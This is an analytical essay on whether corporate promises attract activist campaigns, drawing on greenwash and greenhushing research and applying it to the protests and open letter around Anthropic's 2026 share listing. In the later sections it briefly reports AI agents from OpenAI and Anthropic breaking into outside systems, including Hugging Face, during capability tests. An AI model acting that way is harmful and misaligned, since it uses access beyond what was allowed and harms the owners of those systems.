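The pattern in the second row could occur if the press had covered admired companies' past dealings with activists, so that everyone knew which of them gave way easily but not which ordinary companies did. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that a good reputation makes companies give way. This mistake is a serious possibility under Baron and Diermeier's theory, in which activists look for companies that are likely to give way.

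The third row shows the opposite error, which could occur if activists targeted admired companies for the publicity, regardless of their chances of winning, but targeted ordinary companies only when they expected to win. Admired companies would then seem less likely to give way than they are.

The evidence is mixed on whether activists target companies that are likely to give way or ones that resist. strategy+business' *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics* reports that Eesley and colleagues found more protests and boycotts against companies that had given way before, although these companies faced fewer contentious shareholder votes. In McDonnell and colleagues' data, resistant companies faced nearly three times as many boycotts as receptive ones. The resistant companies were also larger and more often in the news, so activists may have wanted the publicity or had more to complain about.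 Concession rates could therefore be biased in either direction. Researchers could avoid this bias by having a campaign group send the same modest request to companies chosen at random, though few groups would want to use a real campaign that way.

Concession rates also leave out companies that yield early, which often have ample warning. The British animal campaign group Viva! demonstrated against Marks and Spencer over duck farming in 2004 and made Sainsbury's the focus of its Christmas campaign in 2009, so Sainsbury's had five years to see that it might be targeted next.

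Amer and Bonardi (2023), in *Firms, activist attacks, and the forward-looking management of reputational risks*, looked for such early changes among the 350 largest British companies by market value. They argue that a company that improves its environmental practices can expect less damage from a future attack, but also becomes more visible and more likely to attract criticism. They predicted that after an attack on a rival, the benefit would outweigh the risk only for companies in the middle of their industry on environmental performance, and their data supported this. Companies with the best and worst environmental records did not improve their practices in response.

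## Whether being attacked over a promise teaches companies to promise less

Companies with the best environmental records may fail to improve after an attack on a rival because they expect further good works to attract more criticism. Starbucks had reason to expect this, since it was one of the coffee industry's leaders in social responsibility in 1999, when the human rights group Global Exchange began a campaign to make it adopt fair trade practices. Amer and Bonardi quote the group's fair trade director as saying that the company's claiming to be responsible "opens the door for us to target them". By 2000 Starbucks' managers also feared that giving in would make the company look like an easy target to other groups. A rival that saw this might well have decided not to make ethical claims about its coffee.

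If many companies respond to campaigns over broken promises by promising less, activists will have fewer promises to enforce. This will happen only if managers believe that promises attract campaigns and find it cheaper to promise less than to behave better. Their belief doesn't need to be correct. Even if most campaigns target companies because they are famous, a manager who blames the company's advertising will cut it. The loss of promises does harm only if these companies let their conduct slip once nobody can quote a promise back to them, or if other companies no longer learn from their example.

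### Gilad's objection and the case for expecting more good works

In a Jotwell review of King and McDonnell's boycott study, Gilad argues that irresponsible companies have little reason to improve if activists mostly target responsible ones. Gilad calls this outcome "normatively unsatisfactory" and asks activists to consider it.

This doesn't necessarily mean that companies will go quiet. King and McDonnell expected responsible companies to respond to pressure by investing still more in CSR, and Gilad accepts this but hopes the extra investment will be more than talk. Gilad also allows for a more cheerful reading of the boycott data. If announcements of good works are a poor guide to how companies behave, activists may be seeing through the publicity and targeting companies that deserve to be boycotted.

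King and McDonnell's expectation is more convincing for companies that have already made commitments. Their customers and staff would notice a retreat, and they may have employees whose whole job is to keep the commitment. A company that has never promised anything faces neither constraint. Pressure could therefore push committed companies to do more while discouraging others from making any promise at all. A study of boycotted companies would detect only the first effect.

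Companies' extra announcements after boycotts, and the extra donations Georgetown University reported, mostly support King and McDonnell. But a company can say more overall while saying less about the subject of the boycott.

*Into the Dark* (McDonnell and Werner, 2017) found that boycotted companies made smaller campaign contributions through their political action committees, which the public can easily see. Their chief executives gave more personally, and the companies spent more on lobbying. McDonnell and Werner interpret this as companies becoming more covert in their politics. If companies treat their promises the same way, activists who see fewer public statements after a campaign can't assume that the company has changed what it does.

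### Companies that keep quiet about an award

The most direct evidence that companies keep quiet about good conduct comes from *Strategic Silence* (Carlos and Lewis, 2017), a study of companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which lists companies that do well on social and environmental measures. Some of them didn't publicise their place in the index, even though it takes effort to earn and comes from an outside judge. Carlos and Lewis argue that these companies kept quiet to avoid looking hypocritical. Others call this greenhushing.

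An award is a good test because the company has already done the work. A company that doesn't announce a target for 2035 may not have one, but a company that earned a place in the index and didn't mention it has withheld good news. Fear of critics is one possible reason, but a supplier of industrial valves, for example, may think its customers don't care.

This kind of silence harms everyone outside the company, though it does no direct damage to the company's own conduct. Lewis told the Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability that sustainable practices "really take off" when prominent companies like Walmart adopt them, which can't happen if nobody knows they have. In a post for the LSE Business Review, Carlos warns activists and policymakers that their efforts to monitor companies could stifle the practices they want to encourage.

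### How the threat of exposure can silence the cleaner companies

Lyon and Maxwell (2011) use a mathematical model in *Greenwash* to explain why a company with a good record might gain the most from silence. They define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad, in order to create an overly favourable impression. For example, the cruise line Royal Caribbean advertised its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

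In the model, a company has two projects, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not learn the results, and outsiders can't tell whether the manager knows them. The manager can publish a result or withhold it, but can't lie. If the manager publishes one success and nothing else, an activist investigates and may discover that the manager was hiding a failure. If so, the activist runs a campaign that costs the company money. The activist doesn't punish companies that admit a failure or say nothing.

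The manager faces a hard choice only after learning of one success and one failure. Suppose a success adds $100 million to a company's value and a failure adds nothing, and the manager has a 50 percent chance of learning each result. Investors expect 90 percent of a clean company's projects to succeed, but only 20 percent of a dirty company's. The table gives the model's value for the two projects under these invented numbers, in millions of dollars, with and without an expected penalty for greenwash. The expected penalty is $50 million, which is the cost of a campaign multiplied by the chance of one.

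| What the company publishes | Clean, no penalty | Clean, penalty | Dirty, no penalty | Dirty, penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both results | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The success only | 182 | 140 | 111 | 70 |
| Nothing | 164 | 155 | 22 | 22 |

Without a penalty, both companies publish only the success. The penalty makes the clean company go silent, because investors who hear nothing will still think well of it. The dirty company publishes both results, since silence would leave investors expecting two failures. (The penalty lowers the value of publishing only the success by less than $50 million because investors trust good news more when greenwash is risky.)

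The threat of exposure reduces greenwash, but it makes clean companies disclose less and dirty ones disclose more. Lyon and Maxwell use this to explain why studies disagree about whether cleaner companies disclose more or less. Clean companies have more good news to report, but they are less willing to publish a mixed record.

The evidence they cite mostly concerns the dirty companies. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Another study found that companies in environmentally sensitive industries, such as oil and transport, were more likely than others to respond to shareholder resolutions by disclosing their carbon emissions. The support for the claim that clean companies went quiet comes instead from interviews in which managers said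 they avoided promoting their good works for fear of seeming self-serving.

The model also depends on activists leaving silent companies alone. Lyon and Maxwell based this on cases like BP, which activists denounced at the 2002 Earth Summit while paying less attention to Exxon, a prominent climate change sceptic. But McDonnell and colleagues argue in *Taking Aim* that very resistant companies also draw campaigns. If they're right, the safest course would be to say nothing on either side rather than to copy Exxon.

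Honest companies have reason to be nervous too, because it is hard to make an environmental claim that nobody could call misleading. The marketing firm TerraChoice examined 2,219 products with such claims in 2009 and judged that 98 percent had at least one of the faults it called "sins" of greenwashing. In its earlier survey, the most common fault was advertising one green feature, such as recycled paper, without mentioning other environmental costs. By that standard nearly any short claim is greenwashing, so a careful company might prefer to make no claims at all.

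### Utilities that understated their cuts in emissions

Companies sometimes go further than silence and report less than they have achieved, which Kim and Lyon (2014) call brownwash. Their paper, *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, studied 54 US electric utilities that reported cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary government registry between 1995 and 2003. Utilities also had to file records of the fuel they burned, so Kim and Lyon could calculate the true change in emissions and compare it with the claim. Many reports were close to the truth, but some overstated the cuts and others understated them.

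Utilities seem to have understated their cuts because of pressure from shareholders rather than fear of activists. Lyon told the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* that companies "communicate based on who's watching them most closely". Utilities understated their cuts more in states that had deregulated electricity, especially when profits were low. Deregulation ended the government's guarantee of a fair return on investment, so managers had to worry more about shareholders, who might see environmental work as a waste of money. In one study that Kim and Lyon cite, share prices fell by about 1 percent when companies announced voluntary cuts in emissions.

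Kim and Lyon found that scrutiny by activists reduced both exaggeration and understatement in companies' reports, although the effect on understatement was weaker. If scrutiny made companies modest, one would expect more understatement where environmental groups were strong. Growing utilities tended to exaggerate. Kim and Lyon estimate that each percentage point of growth led to 63 percent more exaggeration in a state with no members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, but only 23 percent more in a state with average membership. Part of the link between growth and exaggeration may be arithmetic, since a growing utility burns more fuel and its total emissions can rise even if every project it reports is real. Kim and Lyon control for changes in emissions, which should reduce this problem.

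*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) also treats scrutiny from civil society as a key influence on greenwash. It describes research on "selective disclosure", in which companies publish many unimportant environmental figures and omit the important ones. Kim and Lyon cite a finding from the same line of research that companies disclosed more completely if their home countries had more members of environmental groups.

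However, the utilities in the registry had all chosen to take part. Kim and Lyon had earlier found that pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join. Those that stayed out cut their emissions over the period, while total emissions rose among those that joined and reported cuts. This is consistent with scrutiny discouraging cleaner companies from reporting, an effect that a study of participants alone would miss. But the registry let companies report successful projects without disclosing their total emissions, so some utilities may have stayed out to avoid taking part in something misleading.

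### Fear of hypocrisy and fear of people who oppose the commitment

The utilities show that a company can hide good works from people who dislike the works themselves. Activists have much less control over that problem than over a company's fear of looking hypocritical.

A company can protect itself from a charge of hypocrisy by doing what it says, by claiming less, or by admitting its faults, which the experiments of Jordan and colleagues suggest would soften people's judgement. None of this helps when critics object to the commitment itself. Keeping such a promise fully protects the company from the charge of hypocrisy but makes it more of a target for people who want it to stop. Anti-abortion groups, for example, objected to AT&T giving to Planned Parenthood at all, and would have been angrier if it had given more.

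Many US companies cut back or renamed their diversity programmes in 2025, while the Trump administration was attacking such programmes as illegal discrimination. The pressure came mainly from people who thought the programmes were wrong rather than insincere, so these retreats are poor evidence that activists had punished companies for promising too much. Retreats from climate commitments are harder to classify because companies face both kinds of critic. Environmental groups accuse them of doing less than they claim, while some investors and politicians accuse them of doing too much. A company that deletes a climate target from its website could be trying to avoid criticism from either side.

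Researchers could look at which companies go quiet first to separate these motives, which a count of deleted targets can't do. If companies fear being called hypocrites, those furthest from meeting their targets should stop talking first. If they fear opponents of climate policy, the companies spending the most should go quiet first, particularly where those opponents hold office or control large shareholdings. To distinguish silence from a change in conduct, researchers could also check whether a company that stopped advertising its clean power still buys it.

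Companies also drop promises that turn out to be too expensive or too hard to keep. Anthropic gave broadly this reason in February 2026, when it ended its commitment to pause. Such a retreat doesn't show that a company was afraid of its critics, though they may suspect that it never meant the promise.

### Companies that improve before anyone attacks them

Amer and Bonardi's study of large British companies is the best evidence that pressure leads companies to do more, because it covers companies that activists had not yet attacked. They used a British consumer group's records of criticism of companies and a score out of 100 for each company's environmental performance. When activists attacked at least one company in an industry, rivals in the middle third of that industry scored 5.8 points higher two years later than they otherwise would have (margin of error about ±3.9 points).

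The delay suggests that these companies were changing how they operated, since a donation or press release would have taken much less time. Amer and Bonardi also considered whether rivals were copying the attacked company's improvements, but rejected this explanation because the attacked company had not improved first.

Activists attacked companies in the top third of their industries 4.1 times as often as those in the bottom third, and those in the middle third 2.2 times as often. This could explain why the top third didn't respond, but those companies may also have had less room to improve on a scale that stops at 100. The estimated response of 1 point for the bottom third is less certain. It is based on only 50 companies, and its margin of error is so wide that they may have responded nearly as much as the middle third.

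The study measures conduct, so it doesn't show whether companies became more or less willing to make promises. A company could have cut its pollution so that it would have less to explain, and then said nothing about it. But the study is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the worry, in which the only lesson companies take from an attack on a rival is to avoid drawing attention.

### What activists can do about it

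Carlos's warning implies that activists should give companies some credit for promises they keep. A company that improves can now expect more attention from critics, and it would have less reason to hide its progress if some of that attention were friendly. No study described here tests whether praise from activists makes companies more willing to speak. Kim and Lyon cite some evidence that praise could backfire with investors, from studies in which share prices fell slightly after companies won environmental awards. Activists who want publicity also get less of it by praising a company than by attacking it.

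Gilad's objection suggests putting more pressure on companies that have promised nothing. The most encouraging evidence comes from the resolutions on carbon emissions, in which shareholders asked companies for information and some companies then supplied it. Activists don't need a broken promise to make such a request. One reason to keep targeting the leaders, according to Amer and Bonardi, is that newspapers are more likely to cover those attacks, so more rivals will hear of them. But they didn't compare attacks on leaders with attacks on laggards, so a campaign against a silent company might influence its rivals just as much without punishing anyone for making a promise.

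Pressing silent companies could also lead to more greenwash. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies stay silent partly because it is safe. If activists penalized silence but rarely caught greenwash, some companies would go back to publishing only their good news.

Activists could also ask for commitments that are hard to withdraw. A company can easily delete a slogan, but it would have more trouble dissolving a board committee. McDonnell, King and Soule found that companies with a new committee or public report were still more receptive than their matched partners four years later. But companies will be slower to make commitments they can't easily withdraw, so activists may get fewer of them.

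Lyon and Maxwell suggest encouraging companies to adopt environmental management systems, which include a reliable way of measuring their impact. Once outsiders know a company measures everything, they will assume its silence hides something bad. In the example above, if the clean company's manager had a 95 percent chance of learning each result instead of 50 percent, silence would be worth only about $62 million, less than the $100 million from publishing both results. With the $50 million penalty, the company would no longer stay silent, but it would still leave out the failure about two times in five. Activists would need a larger penalty to stop that.

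Companies may resist for the same reason. Lyon and Maxwell cite research in which many US companies declined to adopt a standard management system in order to limit public access to information about their environmental performance. The utilities had no such choice about their fuel records, which the government required. A company officer had to certify the records, with significant penalties for false statements, and Kim and Lyon could use them to detect both overstatement and understatement. Activists who want similar records from other industries may have to lobby the government to require them.

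## Whether Anthropic has drawn more pressure than its rivals

Anthropic has promised more about safety than its competitors, so if promises attract activists, it should face more campaigns than they do. Events in late November 2026 seemed to fit that prediction, but one week is weak evidence of which company activists generally prefer to target. Between 18 and 23 November, critics published an open letter against Anthropic, protested in San Francisco and New York, and began a hunger strike outside its headquarters. OpenAI was under pressure too, as California had sued it two days before the letter appeared.

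### The week of the share listing

The MisAnthropic Statement went online on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it. CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says the group joined a coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86*, an issue of its newsletter, that it led the statement. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS, which fits the newsletter's account. The difference matters a little because names recruited by one organisation are weaker evidence of widespread anger than a coalition that formed by itself.

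The signatories were still a remarkable group. Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, for the Swiss news site Watson, that about 430 people had signed by the evening of the stock market listing. By 24 November, more than 1,000 had signed. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and the founders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models that anyone can download.

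CAIS accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It also accused the company of weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its commitment to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

In the statement, the critics acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. They name only Anthropic because they believe it alone uses a reputation for safety to advance its "commercial and political ambitions". Researchers in the boycott studies had no such stated reason and had to infer from press releases whether a company's good name had attracted its critics.

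Around a hundred people rallied in the rain outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day of the listing, according to AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026). Their campaign, Ban RSI, asks governments to prohibit recursive self-improvement and developers to give it up voluntarily. The organisers had only a couple of days to plan the rally.

A different crowd also protested that day outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the groups involved, including the climate campaigners Climate Defiance, the city's branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, and Stop Funding Billionaires. Some of their signs read "Stop Tech Oligarchs". People who object to billionaires would have had much the same reason to picket any very large technology listing.

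Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 2 December. Callender was also protesting against RSI.

### Charges that use Anthropic's own words

Critics could use Anthropic's own statements to accuse it of contradicting itself on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic has published warnings that self-improving AI might escape human control, so CAIS didn't have to argue from scratch that RSI is dangerous. Yet Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus how much its business depends on such AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads RSI as the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

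Critics can likewise support their charge about the Responsible Scaling Policy just by comparing two versions of a document that Anthropic wrote. When the policy changed, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, went further and said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Khlaaf also thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, such as the ordinary errors that chatbots make. Anthropic could not have answered that objection by keeping its promise, because Khlaaf objected to what the company had promised.

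The charge about lobbying depends on a looser promise. Anthropic has long argued that a leading AI company has influence in Washington, which it can use to press for adequate regulation. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal from two members of Congress, and thought it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that the leak put a company long seen as the safety-promoting lab on the defensive.

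The contradiction is less clear here because people who care about safety disagree about which bills would help. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz calls the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Anthropic's earlier record is also mixed. In *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026), Lansing contrasts its opposition to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, with its support for the far weaker SB 53. Lansing leaves out that after lawmakers amended SB 1047, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

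Individual critics have also used the company's words against it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for two decades, posts on the forum LessWrong as So8res. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he judges the company by its leaders' own worldview. They say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others would. Soares doesn't claim to know whether that could justify building superintelligence. He argues that anyone who takes on such a responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders haven't done so.

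Anthropic could keep every specific commitment it has made and still fall short of the standard set by what its leaders say they believe about the dangers of AI. A rival whose leaders said less about those dangers would be harder to criticise in this way.

Former employees can make a similar argument from memory. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the late summer of 2026, describes a strategy that kept shifting in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). At first Anthropic was unsure whether it should work on making AI more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Someone at the Ban RSI rally made the same point with a sign that read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier".

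At least one protester was at the rally for reasons other than a broken promise. Raemon's main reasons, given in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026), are that Anthropic is overconfident about handling RSI safely and that its enthusiasm encourages others. Raemon suspects that OpenAI would be less committed to RSI if Anthropic were less committed. This is the familiar case for targeting an industry's leader, and it would apply equally to a leader that had never mentioned safety.

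### Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's general answer, which Lansing quotes from the constitution the company wrote for its Claude models, is that there is no contradiction in building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. The company calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less.

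If the bet is sound, the charge about RSI is much weaker. A company that expected its rivals to build self-improving AI would have reason both to warn about it and to try to get there first. The disagreement is over whether the technology is coming regardless of what Anthropic does. If Raemon is right, Anthropic is helping to create the race it cites as its reason for racing. But CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Both could be true, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

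Zarkesh objects that the bet has no obvious stopping point. If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. Zarkesh came to worry about how high the bar was for any decision that might let the company fall behind. A defender could answer that a high bar makes sense if falling behind really would be dangerous.

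Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the anger over the draft bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's published policy ideas would look like as legislation. The company shared the draft with a few of them. Cimino said the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because ideas such as slowing frontier development were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz accepted that nobody puts every wish into a draft bill, but thought this one was a very poor place to start negotiating.

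*The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun reporting that some Anthropic employees had asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models even if competitors didn't. Dario Amodei responded by urging staff to stop listening to outside activists and saying the company could pace itself without harming its own position.

### Attacks on Anthropic for taking safety seriously

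Some of Anthropic's opponents want it to be less cautious. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of frightening people to get regulations that would suit it. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026), published in *The American Conservative*, attacked the company for refusing to embrace openness and competition. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude is the most serious case.

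Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the company's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The word "disproportionate" implies that competitors with other views might escape the same treatment.

The warning is weaker evidence than it may seem. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers include nearly everything they can think of. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the same part of the filing lists catastrophic risks to humanity and Amodei's personal reputation. Listing a risk shows that it is conceivable, but not how likely Anthropic thinks it is. Still, most companies have no reason to list political retaliation for their views on safety,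 and Anthropic had already experienced some.

These attacks should be counted separately from the accusations of hypocrisy because the two groups of critics want opposite things. A safety advocate who is angry about the Responsible Scaling Policy wants Anthropic to restore its commitments, while an official who thinks the company is obstructive wants it to have fewer. Anthropic can't satisfy both, just as AT&T couldn't satisfy both sides over its donations to Planned Parenthood.

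The MisAnthropic Statement partly hides this division. It accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that people can sign for opposite reasons. The founder of PauseAI probably thinks the regulation Anthropic favours is far too weak, while someone who distributes open models may fear that it would be strong enough to shut out Anthropic's smaller competitors. The coalition's breadth shows that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but not that they share a complaint about broken promises.

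### Campaigns and lawsuits against other developers

California sued OpenAI over the actions of its AI agents, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November 2026. The agents broke into Hugging Face that July during a test of their hacking skills, and the state alleges that this was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had faced earlier suits, including one filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

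OpenAI has also been the main target of consumer boycotts. In February 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given money to a group that supports Donald Trump. The campaign grew at the end of the month, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's US free app chart. Anthropic's reputation for good conduct seems to have made it the obvious alternative.

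Activists have accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise too. *Time* reported in August 2025 that 60 British lawmakers had signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of publishing safety information for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model too late, in breach of commitments it made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had made the same commitments, so the promise alone can't explain why the lawmakers singled out Google. Google's conduct over that model can explain it, and perhaps Google DeepMind's London headquarters can too.

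A few days later, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices, and Michael Trazzi soon began another outside Google DeepMind's. The two strikes are one of the closer comparisons because activists used the same tactic against two developers in the same month. Trazzi asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other developers did too.

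The complaints against Meta and xAI have mostly concerned direct harm. In September 2023 protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office because the company was releasing models that anyone could copy and alter. In August 2025 US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children. That month Meta's conduct also prompted 44 attorneys general to write to about a dozen AI companies, including Anthropic, about children's safety. In Memphis, the civil rights organisation NAACP threatened to sue xAI over pollution from the gas turbines at its data centre. California's attorney general began investigating xAI in January 2026, after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of women and children without their consent.

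The table takes its events from prominent news coverage because the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, doesn't track campaigns against developers. Each row is a protest, boycott, open letter, lawsuit, official inquiry or formal threat to sue that pressed one developer to behave better. The table leaves out copyright and commercial disputes, letters to the whole industry, and attacks on a company for being too cautious.

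| Developer | Date | Event | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Hunger strike, San Francisco | Racing to build dangerous AI |
| | 18 November 2026 | MisAnthropic Statement | Conduct contradicts safety claims |
| | 19 November 2026 | Ban RSI rally, San Francisco | Self-improving AI |
| | 19 November 2026 | Protest at Nasdaq, New York | Concentrated wealth, AI bubble |
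| | 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike, San Francisco | Self-improving AI |
| OpenAI | February 2024 | Protest, San Francisco | Dropped its ban on military use |
| | April 2025 | Open letter to attorneys general | Restructuring betrays its charitable purpose |
| | August 2025 | Raine family's lawsuit | A user's death |
| | February 2026 | QuitGPT boycott | Political donation, later military work |
| | 16 November 2026 | California's lawsuit | Inadequate safeguards |
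| Google DeepMind | August 2025 | UK lawmakers' letter | Broke a safety commitment |
| | September 2025 | Hunger strike, London | Racing to build dangerous AI |
| xAI | June 2025 | NAACP's threat to sue | Air pollution |
| | January 2026 | California's investigation | Sexual images made without consent |
| Meta | September 2023 | Protest, San Francisco | Releasing models that anyone can alter |
| | August 2025 | Senator's inquiry | Chatbots' conversations with children |

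The equal totals for Anthropic and OpenAI don't mean much. The table is a sample, and a thorough search would add rows for every developer, probably most of all for OpenAI, which has faced many more lawsuits over users' deaths. The table also counts a one-person hunger strike the same as a lawsuit by a state of nearly 40 million people.

Four of Anthropic's five rows fall within six days. The same table drawn up on 17 November 2026 would have had five rows for OpenAI and one for Anthropic. Anthropic had already presented itself as the careful developer for years by then, so it is hard to argue that its promises had been attracting more campaigns all along.

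OpenAI's critics accused it of breaking its own commitments in both the 2024 protest and the 2025 letter, and the British lawmakers accused Google of the same. Meta and xAI, which have said less about safety, faced complaints mainly about harm to particular people. This is roughly what the liability view predicts, but it is also partly true by definition, because nobody can accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made.

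### Explanations other than Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's share listing is the most obvious rival explanation, since any activist who wanted publicity would have found that week attractive. The MisAnthropic Statement opens by saying its signatories acted "in light of" the offering, and both street protests took place on the day of the listing. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the listing as the largest ever and the first by a company that works only on AI. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

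The listing can't explain all the criticism, because some of it is older. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, had made similar charges by December 2025. It called Anthropic's governance weak and accused the company of hiding clauses in severance agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. According to the post, Anthropic dropped the practice only after the public had criticised OpenAI for something similar, so on that issue the company that branded itself less on safety faced the outcry first.

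Critics probably based their argument on the company's promises and used the listing as an occasion to make it. The prospectus also gave them new statements to quote. A private company can tell journalists that it worries about RSI while telling investors in confidence how much it stands to gain, but a company that sells shares to the public has to put its plans in a document that its critics can read.

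Size is a weaker explanation for the difference between developers, although it helps to explain why people protest against Anthropic at all. Google and Meta were very large companies long before Anthropic existed, and neither has faced anything quite like the MisAnthropic Statement. But a conglomerate's size is a poor measure of its importance in AI. If activists target the developer they think is leading the race, Anthropic would have become a better target as its models and revenue grew, whatever it had promised.

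Incidents explain the lawsuits better than they explain the letters. California needed an alleged wrong to sue over, and the attack on Hugging Face provided one. If activists went after the developer with the worst recent incident, they would probably have written their statement about OpenAI. Even Thomas Wolf signed it, only four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company he co-founded. The comparison isn't clean, however, because Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its own models had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. The signatories may have thought the two companies' conduct was about equally bad, in which case Anthropic's safety claims could have decided which company they wrote about.

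Street protests depend partly on where a company's offices are. CAIS is in San Francisco, many of the people who worry most about AI live in or near the city, and Anthropic's headquarters are downtown, where a hundred people can gather at short notice. This could explain why Anthropic sees more protests than xAI, but not a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, which is also based in San Francisco.

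Activists may put more pressure on a company they are socially close to than on a distant one. Anthropic grew out of the same safety movement as many of its critics, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and that movement. People are often angrier with a former ally than with a stranger who behaves worse. This would produce much the same pattern as the liability view, because the ideals that once made Anthropic an ally are also the ones it advertises.

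Jacob Coxon's resignation suggests that some insiders see little difference between the companies. Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026. He said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper raised the danger of AI with Amodei, Amodei replied that Anthropic wasn't Coxon's main concern. Soares notes that Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

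A cleaner test would compare Anthropic with a rival that built similar models in the same city and had promised nothing. OpenAI is the nearest match, but it has made promises too. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that was supposed to benefit all of humanity, and its 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that comes close to building human-level AI first. The 2025 letter to the attorneys general held OpenAI to its founding purpose, much as CAIS held Anthropic to its claims about safety. Meta and xAI have promised less, but they differ from Anthropic in almost every other way. Meta runs the world's largest social networks, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk, who attracts a good deal of opposition for reasons unrelated to AI.

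People most want to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, but both companies made large promises. If both draw many campaigns over broken promises, the liability view could be correct even if Anthropic faces no more pressure than OpenAI.

### Goodwill and fear among the critics

Tadepalli thought the Ban RSI rally was well attended and encouraging, but also "way too friendly to Anthropic". Some signs had jokes that only people in the field would understand, and the sign about pushing the frontier appealed to the company's conscience. One speaker drew cheers by ending with "shut it down!", then took the microphone back to explain that "it" meant RSI. Tadepalli worried that a reporter would see the rally as a squabble among insiders.

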